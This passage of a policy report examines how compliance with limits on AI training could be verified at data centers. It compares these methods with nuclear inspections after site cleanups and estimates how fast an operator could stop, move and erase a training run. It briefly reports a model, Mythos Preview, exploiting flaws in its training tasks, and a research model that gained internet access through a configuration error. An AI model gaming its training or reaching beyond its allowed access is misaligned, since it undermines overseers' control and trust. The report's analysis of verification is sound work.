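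Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* explains that the comparison is with ordinary software that only reads prompts. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On those figures, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast.

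Inspectors would need proofs for only a sample of requests. Even if proving a request takes 72 times the GPU time of running it, proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. But an operator would have to change its service first. According to Infobae, the prototype's main restrictions are that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, works only with models that use part of their weights for each token, and requires whole-number arithmetic without random sampling. Ticong reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the model, and none matched its top choice at every position.

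Most importantly for a suspected training run, FlashProve proves inference, not training. An operator could provide valid proofs for all its customers' answers while training a model on other accelerators in the same building, or on the same accelerators at different times.

Proving training is much harder because training takes far longer, usually involves randomness, and builds each step on the last, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needed just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. A frontier model can have tens of thousands of times as many weights. Another system has proved single steps of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model, at about 250 seconds per step.

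Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe a different approach could make proofs of large training runs practical. The trainer would publish fingerprints of the model design, starting weights and data before the run. At each step of the run, it would record fingerprints of intermediate results, while taps recorded traffic between servers. An auditor would choose steps at random, and the trainer would repeat each one and prove that a sample of its calculations matched the earlier fingerprints.

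The paper estimates that the system would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's largest Llama 3, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The first version wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, so it would exclude much of current frontier training.

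The proposal also requires the operator to keep enough checkpoints, even if inspectors have all the fingerprints. Each copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the trainer would keep the weights from only the most recent steps, perhaps 100 of them (81 terabytes). To check an older step, the trainer would have to start from a saved checkpoint and repeat the training from there to that step.

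### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues combine technical checks and human sources into six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside AI chips, including attestation.
2. Network taps, with analysis of the traffic they record.
3. Sensors for power use and similar measurements, combined with recomputation of declared work.
4. Programs that protect and encourage whistleblowers.
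5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering by individual states.

The layers were chosen to be largely independent, so that a weakness in one needn't undermine the others. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself. They are not fully independent, since an inspecting state might depend on the same trusted computers to analyze both tap recordings and sensor data.

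States could start interviews and whistleblower programs with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to get around the chip-based methods, taps and sensors until these have undergone substantial further research and testing. They recommend pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

The installation date matters as much as technical progress for the reference site. The table assumes that each method works as its designers intend, but nobody has yet shown this for most of them at this scale.

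| Method | First visit, nothing installed | Work under way | Past training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Identifies supported chips and their current software | Useful if the approved software can't train models | Only if chips kept signed logs during the run |
| Repeating customer requests | Possible for requests that inspectors choose on the spot | Possible, but also matches reinforcement-learning attempts | Needs fingerprints recorded at the time |
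| Proof-of-learning | Only if the operator admits the run and hands over its checkpoints | Possible for declared training | Needs saved checkpoints, preferably with fingerprints from the time |
| Proof-of-training-data | Same as proof-of-learning | Possible for declared training, but weak against extra data | Needs saved checkpoints and data |
| Training Witnesses | No | Only for updates made after installation | Only if installed before the run |
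| Network taps | No | Only after secure installation | Only if installed before the run |
| Memory wiping | Experimental, and destroys evidence | Stops the work | No |
| FlashProve | No | Only for a service adapted to it | No, because it proves inference only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a large training run | No | No working system | Would have to be in place before the run |

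## What was left after nuclear sites were cleaned

If a data center has no monitoring equipment, inspectors have to reconstruct work that may have stopped before they arrived. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar task several times since 1991, after states removed machines, rebuilt rooms or leveled whole sites. They relied mainly on environmental sampling, the search for microscopic traces of nuclear material on surfaces and in soil.

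### How environmental sampling works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment. Enrichment plants usually use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that partly separate the two isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight). The uranium passes through them as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Any gas that leaks reacts with moisture in the air and settles as fine dust.

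Reactor work also releases particles, mainly when workers turn uranium powder into fuel or cut up and dissolve used fuel. Uranium particles in dust can reveal past as well as current activities at a site, according to *Environmental sample analysis*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Inspectors wipe floors, ducts and machines with cotton cloths 10 centimeters square. They can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material this way, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimeter across weighs nearly six trillionths of a gram and contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the proportions of its isotopes.

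The cloths go to the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Staff there remove every reference to the country and place, screen the cloths for radioactivity, and send most of them to laboratories in member states. The agency also mixes in disguised control samples to check the laboratories' accuracy. In 2021, it collected more than 470 samples, and 16 outside laboratories analyzed about 80% of them.

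The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) describes two methods. In bulk analysis, a laboratory burns the whole cloth to ash, dissolves the ash, and measures its uranium and plutonium. In particle analysis, the laboratory examines specks one at a time. Suppose a cloth picks up one speck of uranium enriched to 36% and 50 specks of natural uranium of the same size. Bulk analysis would give an average enrichment of about 1.4%, and only particle analysis would reveal the highly enriched speck.

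| What the laboratory finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 0.7% uranium-235 | Natural uranium, which may still have gone through chemical processing |
| More than that, but below 20% | Low-enriched uranium, mostly for power reactors |
| 20% or more | Highly enriched uranium, for some research reactors, submarines or bombs |
| Less than 0.7% | Depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment |
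| Uranium-236 | Uranium that has been through a reactor |
| Plutonium | Material made in a reactor |

Laboratories can also estimate when plutonium was last purified, because one of its isotopes decays into another element at a known rate. About 38% of that isotope is gone after ten years. Iran told inspectors that it had stopped separating plutonium in 1993, but preliminary tests on its plutonium solutions indicated that it could have separated some after that, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). A speck of uranium is much harder to date because uranium decays very slowly.

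Inspectors who spend three days at a site may not have their main finding until weeks or months after they leave, because sample results take time. The agency was able to discuss results from one set of August 2003 samples with Iran on September 16, two to seven weeks later. Results from samples taken in Syria in June 2008 took four months. Results from routine samples taken at a research reactor in Damascus took about nine months, according to NS Energy's *IAEA says uranium traces discovered at second Syrian site* (2009).

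### Machines removed from buildings that stayed

Iraq had hidden an enrichment program alongside civilian facilities that the IAEA regularly inspected. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded in April 1991 that it declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors arrived in May, but Iraqi crews had already removed much of the equipment. On June 28, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with parts of calutrons, which are large machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in early July.

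Iraqi officials had invented explanations for the equipment they left behind. Inspectors took samples in and near the buildings and wiped dust from machines. The analyses "played a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories", according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. These inspectors were backed by the victors' army and had far broader rights than the IAEA normally has. Even so, arguments over whether Iraq had declared everything continued for years.

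Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran is a better example of cleaning under ordinary inspection rules. The IAEA had been asking about Iran's enrichment work since August 2002. In February 2003, Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said nobody had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material, and refused inspectors access. Iran first let them in that March, but didn't let them take samples. It then moved the equipment to another company's premises and renovated one of the buildings.

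When inspectors finally took samples in August, they found both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted to having tested centrifuges at the workshop with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. But because of the renovation, inspectors never saw the machines in place, so they couldn't sample a machine and the floor beneath it together.

Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2%, and that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. Some samples contained uranium enriched to about 70%. The 36% material was the hardest to explain. It was mainly in one room, but also on balancing machines that Iran had moved from the workshop to another site. Officials told Arms Control Today, a magazine on weapons policy, that such uranium had been used as fuel for Soviet-designed research reactors and for submarines.

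The samples from the workshop contained practically no depleted uranium, which supported Iran's account. A plant typically leaves about 86 kilograms of depleted uranium for each kilogram of 36% uranium it makes from natural uranium. But the tests Iran admitted to must also have produced some depleted uranium there, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. By November 2004, the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at Kalaye and other centrifuge sites. It concluded that month that the samples tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, but it kept investigating other explanations, including secret enrichment.

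In May 2003, the IAEA asked to visit a laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad. That same month, Iran dismantled the equipment and moved it, with the uranium metal, to a warehouse in Karaj. Inspectors could visit the laboratory in August but could not take samples until early October. Later that month, Iran admitted that it had run enrichment experiments there, and a week later it showed inspectors the equipment and uranium.

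### Sites leveled or emptied

Between about January and March 2004, crews dismantled the buildings at Lavizan-Shian, a Defense Ministry research site in Tehran, carted away the rubble and scraped the ground. An Iranian opposition group had named the site in May 2003 as a center for biological weapons research, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. Outsiders later learned that the site had received a whole-body counter, a device that measures radioactivity inside a person.

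The IAEA asked for access on June 22, 2004, and its inspectors were there six days later (IAEA 2004). Soil and plant samples contained no nuclear material, but the agency warned that the razing had made detection very difficult and that, with the buildings gone, it couldn't verify what had happened in them. Iran said the Defense Ministry had cleared the land because of a dispute with the city, and provided supporting documents.

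Inspectors later found uranium particles on vacuum equipment from Lavizan-Shian that the cleanup had missed, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). But in 2020, the IAEA judged that another visit to the site itself would have "no verification value", as *Iran Defies the IAEA* (2020) reports.

In Syria, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour on September 6, 2007. Other governments told the IAEA the following April that it had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. The earliest commercial satellite image the agency could get after the bombing was taken 48 days later, on October 24, and shows that Syria had already cleared and leveled much of the site. The agency asked for access on May 2, 2008, and took samples on June 23, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008).

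The laboratories found what the agency called a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria replied that one sample contained only three particles, that four others taken within 30 meters of it contained none, and that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. The particles also fit poorly with the accusers' claim that nobody had put nuclear material into the reactor yet. Inspectors wanted to sample the rubble and any salvaged equipment, but Syria said in August 2009 that it had disposed of the debris, according to the IAEA (2009).

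The agency had also asked to see three other places that might be connected with the building. Shortly afterward, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at these places. Syria didn't let inspectors take samples at any of them until 2024. At one, 16 years after the landscaping, they found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. The new Syrian government had no explanation for them, according to a restricted IAEA report quoted by SpaceWar.

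The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and asked for access in early 2012. According to an analysis quoted by the newspaper Iran Times, satellite images from April 9 and July 25 show that Iran then removed the roads and part of the security fence, and bulldozed the ground around the buildings.

Iranian technicians finally took the samples in September 2015, while the IAEA monitored them. In December, the agency reported finding two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to check.

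The last case is a storage yard at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material there and had begun to move it. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, after the containers had gone, and found processed natural uranium. The IAEA didn't find Iran's explanations credible. In 2024, it still had unresolved questions about Turquzabad, Lavizan-Shian and two other sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024).

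### How long the cleanups took

In the table, the delay before sampling starts with the agency's request for access, except for Iraq, where it starts with the Security Council's demand, and Turquzabad, where it starts with Netanyahu's speech.

| Site | Cleanup | Delay before sampling | Time until results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Weeks, spring 1991 | About 6 weeks | – |
| Lashkar Ab'ad | Under a month, May 2003 | About 5 months | – |
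| Kalaye Electric | Up to 5 months, March to August 2003 | About 6 months | 2 to 7 weeks |
| Lavizan-Shian | About 3 months, early 2004 | 6 days | 2 to 3 months |
| Dair Alzour | At most 48 days, autumn 2007 | 52 days | 4 months |
| Syrian site linked to Dair Alzour | Soon after May 2, 2008 | About 16 years | 8 to 20 months |
| Parchin | About 15 weeks, April to July 2012 | Over 3 years | About 10 weeks |
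| Turquzabad | During 2018 | About 5 months | Up to 9 months |

Clearing land or renovating a building took weeks or months, though some of these figures are only upper limits. No published images show which day the bulldozers left Dair Alzour, so Syria may have needed much less than 48 days.

Demolition was often visible in satellite images. Photographs of Lavizan-Shian taken before and after showed that the buildings had gone, and at Parchin analysts could follow the work over several months. They could not tell from the images what the cleanup was meant to hide, because a city reclaiming its land would also have used bulldozers. At Kalaye, satellites could not detect the renovation because it was inside a building. Inspectors noticed it because they had already been there in March.

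The agency's rules allow it to request access at a day's notice, so most of the delay came from refusals and negotiations. At Parchin and the three additional Syrian locations, cleanup began soon after the request, which suggests that the request may have prompted it. At Lavizan-Shian, the exception, Iran let inspectors in within six days, but by then the site had been bare for about three months.

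### Why traces didn't settle the disputes

Uranium particles survived the removal of equipment, a renovation, an air strike followed by bulldozing, and 16 years in Syrian soil or buildings. They also traveled with equipment, including the balancing machines from Kalaye and the vacuum equipment from Lavizan-Shian. A state that wants to remove every trace therefore has to clean or destroy both the site and everything it takes away.

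Particles show that nuclear material was once present on a surface, but not how it got there. Iran said the particles at Kalaye came from imported centrifuge parts, and Syria said those at Dair Alzour came from Israeli missiles. To test such claims, the IAEA needed samples from places the suspect state didn't control. It had to ask the country that had supplied most of the centrifuge parts for permission to sample there, and it planned to ask Israel about the missiles.

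Natural uranium is especially ambiguous because it occurs at many stages of a nuclear program, from ore processing to the fuel of some reactors. The 36% enriched uranium found at Kalaye was more informative because few activities use it. But the laboratories still couldn't tell whether someone had enriched it in that room or carried it in on a machine.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. In December 2003, the agency sampled two instruments in Karaj that Iran admitted it had used to analyze uranium for its laser program. The samples contained no uranium particles, so inspectors who relied on them alone would have reached the wrong conclusion. The clean soil at Lavizan-Shian is therefore weak evidence of what the Defense Ministry did there, especially because it came from ground that crews had already scraped.

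### Enriched uranium that inspectors can't find

Enriched uranium can be removed faster than buildings and large machines. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. As solid uranium hexafluoride, Iran's stock would weigh about 650 kilograms and fill about 130 liters. Operators have to divide it among small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but it would still fit on one truck.

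A truck carried 18 containers into a tunnel at Isfahan shortly before the attacks, according to Particle.news' *IAEA Says Most of Iran’s 60% Enriched Uranium Likely Stored in Isfahan* (2026), an automated summary of Associated Press reporting. Images of the truck can't show what the containers held. The IAEA knew that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in that tunnel complex, and in February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount of the uranium was probably still there.

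Inspectors haven't been able to check, because they stopped work when the bombing began and Iran has not let them back into the facilities that were hit. The agency said in a restricted report of November 13, 2026 that it still couldn't verify where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Four Western governments said in a statement that inspectors had made on-site checks only at the Bushehr power plant since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

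The agency describes this as a loss of continuity of knowledge. It had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms itself, so it knew Iran's stock well until June 2025. Once regular inspections stopped, it could no longer tell where the uranium was. If inspectors get into the tunnels, they could use swipes to confirm that highly enriched uranium was once there, but not how much there was or where it went. To account for the stock, they would have to find the containers, weigh them and measure the contents.

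Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's case shows that a state can keep the most important material out of inspectors' sight for well over a year without demolishing anything. It doesn't prove that Iran moved its uranium to deceive inspectors. Iran had an obvious reason to protect the uranium from bombs, and some of it may lie under rubble.

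### Cleanups that nobody discovered

We know about all these cases because an opposition group, an intelligence service or an analyst with satellite images noticed something. If a state cleaned a site before anyone suspected it, that site isn't in the table, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often cleanup works.

Samples showed clear evidence of nuclear material at four of the six main sites (Iraq, Kalaye, Dair Alzour and Turquzabad). If states had also cleaned 14 sites that nobody ever suspected, the true rate would be four in 20 rather than four in six. The actual number of unsuspected sites is unknown and could be zero or well above 14.

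Some nuclear weapons programs may never have been detected, since others stayed hidden for years. Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear facilities for years without detecting the weapons program beside them, which was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and didn't disclose this until 1993.

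The list of cases probably leaves out false alarms too. In October 2003, the IAEA visited three places in an industrial complex at Kolahdouz in Tehran that public reports had linked to enrichment. Inspectors saw no sign of enrichment work, and their samples contained no indication of nuclear material. They would expect the same result from a factory that had never done such work and from one that had been cleaned well enough.

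## How fast a training run can be stopped, moved and erased

The cleanups in Iran and Syria took up to several months because crews had to remove machines, rubble and soil. A training run leaves mostly files, and its complete current state can fit on one large drive. Engineers have published good figures for how long it takes to save and restart such runs, because they have to do it whenever a big cluster fails. Most of those figures are in minutes, but they don't cover the chips, the building or the records that other companies hold.

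### Stopping a run

An operator can stop a training run within seconds by ending its programs. Any computation since the last checkpoint is then lost, unless the operator saves a new one first. SNIA (2026), an association of data-storage companies, lists pausing and resuming among the ordinary uses of checkpoints.

A full checkpoint holds the weights, the state of the random-number generators, and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training software uses to adjust each weight. The optimizer state often takes up the most space. For a model with 10^12 weights, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and the full training state takes up 14 terabytes at about 14 bytes per weight. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, an industry group that tests computer systems, gives 18 terabytes for a model of roughly this size. The difference may come from rounding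 the model's size. StorageReview puts the largest model in the group's newest storage test at 1.25 trillion weights, which would take up about 18 terabytes at 14 bytes each.

Saving 14 terabytes takes a few minutes at most on the storage that large runs use. VAST Data, a storage company, measured checkpoint speeds of 50 to 200 gigabytes per second across 40 production training runs, which would save 14 terabytes in 70 to 280 seconds. The chips can keep training during most of that time while the data moves to storage in the background. Lockwood, who analyzed more than 85,000 checkpoints from these runs for VAST, concluded that vendors often recommend more speed than training needs, a finding that goes against the company's interest in selling such storage. A much faster storage system at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago saved a full checkpoint of Meta's largest Llama 3 model in under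 10 seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*.

The amount of work lost in an abrupt stop depends on how often the operator saves. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that if the Llama 3 run saved every 30 minutes, a failure would waste 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours. At the reference site, the same 15 minutes would be 25,000 accelerator-hours.

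Operators choose the interval by weighing the cost of saving against the cost of repeating lost work, as StorageNewsletter (2025) explains. A common approximation is:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

The failure rates given earlier for the reference site mean one interruption every 18 to 50 minutes. If each save takes 70 to 280 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 6 to 22 minutes. The formula assumes that the chips sit idle during a save, so an operator that saves in the background might save more often. Smaller jobs fail less often, so they can go longer between saves. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes training a model with 2.3 billion weights on 64 servers and saving every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours.

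Resuming a run takes longer than stopping it. *TierCheck* (2026) divides the time to resume into loading the checkpoint and repeating the steps lost since the last save. After an orderly stop, there are no steps to repeat. An ordinary restart of the small model took 150 seconds, but in one simulated failure the run had gone 2,366 steps past its last save, and repeating them would have taken another 82 minutes.

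Large clusters also have to set up communication among all their chips again. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this alone took 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, with 2,048 GPUs. Newer software seems faster, since Salpekar and colleagues describe restarts of up to 10 minutes on about 98,000 GPUs.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 for safety reasons and later resumed it. These pauses are the best public evidence that leading AI companies can halt training for weeks and then continue, though none of them was related to an inspection.

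| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threw away part of a reinforcement-learning run in February | Went back three days |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks, summer | Several weeks, some for longer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, summer | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 |
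| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model, November | At least six weeks |

The February case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is the most direct evidence. Engineers noticed that the model Mythos Preview had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks. They returned to a checkpoint from before this happened, changed the tasks and resumed training. The company had therefore kept a usable copy that was at least three days old. Old copies make a run easier to resume but also give inspectors more files to find.

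OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that during the summer pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, the company reviewed its suspended workloads one by one before letting them resume. A significant number were still suspended on August 18, about a month after the company first noticed the break-in. The largest run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

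OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

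Anthropic's delay in November is weaker evidence because the run hadn't started, so the delay doesn't show how well a run can resume. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Smaller research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

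All of this comes from the companies themselves, and their accounts don't include how many minutes it took to stop or restart a run. The long delays came from rebuilding security. Under the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection of an undeclared site can last up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days, from the first notice. Both companies voluntarily accepted longer interruptions, even though Amodei says competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would probably not deter a state from halting a run until inspectors had left.

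The decision to stop can take longer than the stop itself. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects dangerous behavior by a model. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Those are targets for an emergency the company has planned for. A government ministry and an operator that had never discussed an inspection could easily take a day to decide.

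### Moving a run to another site

The minimum time to send a checkpoint elsewhere is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line. The table gives this time for the model with 10^12 weights.

| Line speed in gigabits per second | Weights only, 2 terabytes | Full training state, 14 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
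| 400 | 40 seconds | 4.7 minutes |

Real transfers take longer, because the line carries other traffic and the receiving storage has to keep up. If a run gets only half of a 100-gigabit line, sending the full state takes 37 minutes. The cluster's own storage is unlikely to slow the transfer, because even the slowest rate that VAST Data measured, 50 gigabytes per second, is four times what a 100-gigabit line can carry. Copying the state onto a single drive that writes 3 gigabytes per second would take 78 minutes.

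Security rules can slow a transfer much more than the hardware does. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and OpenAI has separated its riskier workloads from the internet. These measures are meant to stop thieves and misbehaving AI agents, and the operator can grant itself an exception. But staff would have to request the exception, approve it and change the settings. Those steps leave records, and several people would remember an urgent request to send 14 terabytes out of the building on the day the inspection notice arrived.

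To continue elsewhere, the run also needs a site with enough free accelerators, compatible software and the training data. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens at four bytes each takes up 80 terabytes, and sending it at 100 gigabits per second would add 1.8 hours unless the site already has a copy. The new site doesn't need the same number of chips. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a system in regular use that rearranges a checkpoint for a different number of chips while loading it. A run that moved from 100,000 accelerators to 50,000 of the same kind would continue at about half the speed.

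In the fastest plausible case, a second site would already have the data and software, and the published times for saving, sending and restarting the run would add up to about 40 minutes. OpenAI's experience over the summer, when many of its workloads waited weeks to migrate to more secure environments, is a better guide to an unprepared move. A run already spread across several sites, like Google's experiment with eight groups of machines, wouldn't have to move.

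### Erasing the files

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current American guidance on erasing storage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. The July 2025 draft (NIST, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so whether a file counts as erased depends on how much effort the person looking for it can make.

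Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes the guidance's three levels. Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach and protects against simple attempts to recover the data. Purging is meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, for instance by destroying an encryption key. Destroying means shredding or burning the drive.

Key destruction works on drives that encrypt everything they store. The data stay where they are, but without the key they look like random numbers. Destroying the key takes seconds however much the drive holds, and many drives can do it at once. NIST (2025) says its revised guidance covers more kinds of keys and explains when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable. Such keys matter to inspectors because a backup copy would make the data readable again. The method also fails if some of the data were never encrypted, or if the manufacturer implemented it badly.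 NIST says the revision addresses how far users can trust the vendor's implementation.

Overwriting a drive takes as long as filling it. StorageReview tested checkpoints on solid-state drives of 7.68 and 61.44 terabytes. At an assumed 3 gigabytes per second, overwriting the smaller one would take 43 minutes and the larger one 5.7 hours. Drives can be overwritten in parallel, so a whole cluster may take little longer than its largest drive.

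The time needed for physical destruction does depend on the number of drives. Suppose the reference site has eight drives in each of its 12,500 servers and another 1,000 in shared storage, for a total of 101,000. If a technician needs two minutes to remove and shred each drive, 50 technicians would need about 67 hours.

| Method | Time at the reference site | What inspectors might still find |
|---|---|---|
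| Ordinary deletion | Seconds to minutes | Much of the data, until something overwrites it |
| Destroying encryption keys | Seconds per drive | Backup keys, unencrypted data, copies on other drives |
| Overwriting | 43 minutes to about 6 hours | Remnants in spare areas of the drive |
| Shredding | About 3 days | Empty slots where the server's parts list shows a drive |

Only shredding the drives takes longer than the 24 hours' notice that nuclear inspectors give under the Additional Protocol. But a freshly wiped drive looks different from one in normal use, and many solid-state drives keep a count of all the data ever written to them, which an ordinary wipe doesn't usually reset. An operator that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every half hour for ninety days would have written 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60 petabytes, even if it kept only the last few. Many other workloads write data too,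 so inspectors could treat a high count as a reason to ask questions but not as proof of training.

Data in rented cloud storage are harder for both inspectors and the customer to reach. The customer can't shred drives held by the cloud company. According to NIST (2025), the 2025 draft therefore added "logical sanitization" to cover storage such as the cloud. The customer depends on the company to erase the data and can't easily verify that it did. The company may also have its own record of what the customer stored and when.

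### What an operator can't change in hours

The accelerators are the hardest evidence to remove. Suppose a crew of four needs two hours to disconnect a rack from its power, network and coolant and roll it out. Emptying the reference site would then take 20,000 person-hours, or more than eight days with 100 technicians working around the clock. It would also take 125 truckloads at 20 racks per truck. Removing only the servers might take under three days at half an hour each, but the 2,500 empty racks, with power and cooling attached, would still suggest that the building had held a large cluster. The substation, chillers and generators would also still be there, as in every earlier satellite image.

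The operator also cannot quickly change its employees' memories or the records of utilities, manufacturers, customs offices and banks. A powerful host state could pressure domestic organizations, but would have far less influence over a chipmaker or cloud company abroad.

Copies of a model may be stored in more than one place. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes customers that keep training data and checkpoints in two tiers, one for speed and one for long-term storage. Engineers add such copies because losing a checkpoint can waste weeks of computing. To remove the model completely, an operator would have to find and delete every copy, and so destroy the product of the whole run. Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the reference site another 29 days, so the operator has a strong reason to keep at least one copy. Inspectors who found nothing in the building should therefore ask what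 storage the operator uses elsewhere.

### When a gap is evidence

A missing record can mean that someone removed it, but logs also disappear for ordinary reasons. Disks fill up, software updates break logging, and many companies delete old logs on a schedule to save space or comply with privacy law. The NIST guidance encourages organizations to set up a regular program for wiping storage before they reuse or discard it, so a rack of blank drives may be the result of routine practice.

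Missing records are stronger evidence of deliberate deletion when several independent systems have lost them for the same period. Suppose each of three systems has a 5% chance of losing a given week's records by accident. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three lose that week's records is one in 8,000. If all three systems stored their logs on the same disk, it is still 5%. Inspectors would therefore have to find out how the logs were stored before treating the gap as evidence of deletion. It is also much more suspicious if an operator erased last month's logs on the day of the notice than if its system had for years erased everything older than 30 days.

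For a sudden fall in power use, inspectors can check how often such falls happen anyway. Suppose the utility's records for the past ninety days show three falls of more than 30% that lasted over a day. The chance of another one starting by coincidence in the six hours after the notice is

3 falls × 6 hours ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 0.8%

At a site where the load falls that far every night, a drop on the evening of the notice would mean very little.

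Inspectors can also easily test some innocent explanations by how long the load stays low. *MoFa* (2025) notes that a single failed GPU can halt an entire training job, but given the restart times above, the load should recover within about 20 minutes. A finished job or a lost customer can keep the load low for much longer, and the operator should have paperwork for either.

Training may also have stopped for an innocent reason, as it did in the pauses of 2026. Inspectors who had visited OpenAI in the last week of September would have found frontier training stopped, the network recently changed and staff rebuilding the research environment, all for the company's own reasons. An operator that has broken no rule may also react to the notice, for example by shutting down a hall, either to protect a customer's secrets or because its lawyers want everything left as it is. The 0.8% accounts only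 for coincidence, so it isn't the chance that the operator is innocent.

A steady load doesn't clear the operator either, because other work may have taken over the chips. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready, so if states agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to switch off data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is much easier to check from outside than a switch to other work.

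### Whether a data center is easier to clean than a nuclear site

An operator could clearly remove a training run's files before a short-notice inspection. The operator can send the state of a frontier run out of the building in 19 minutes and make the remaining copies unreadable within hours, with no demolition visible from outside. Computation also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Syria after 16 years, or those that Iran left behind at Kalaye despite having months to renovate the building.

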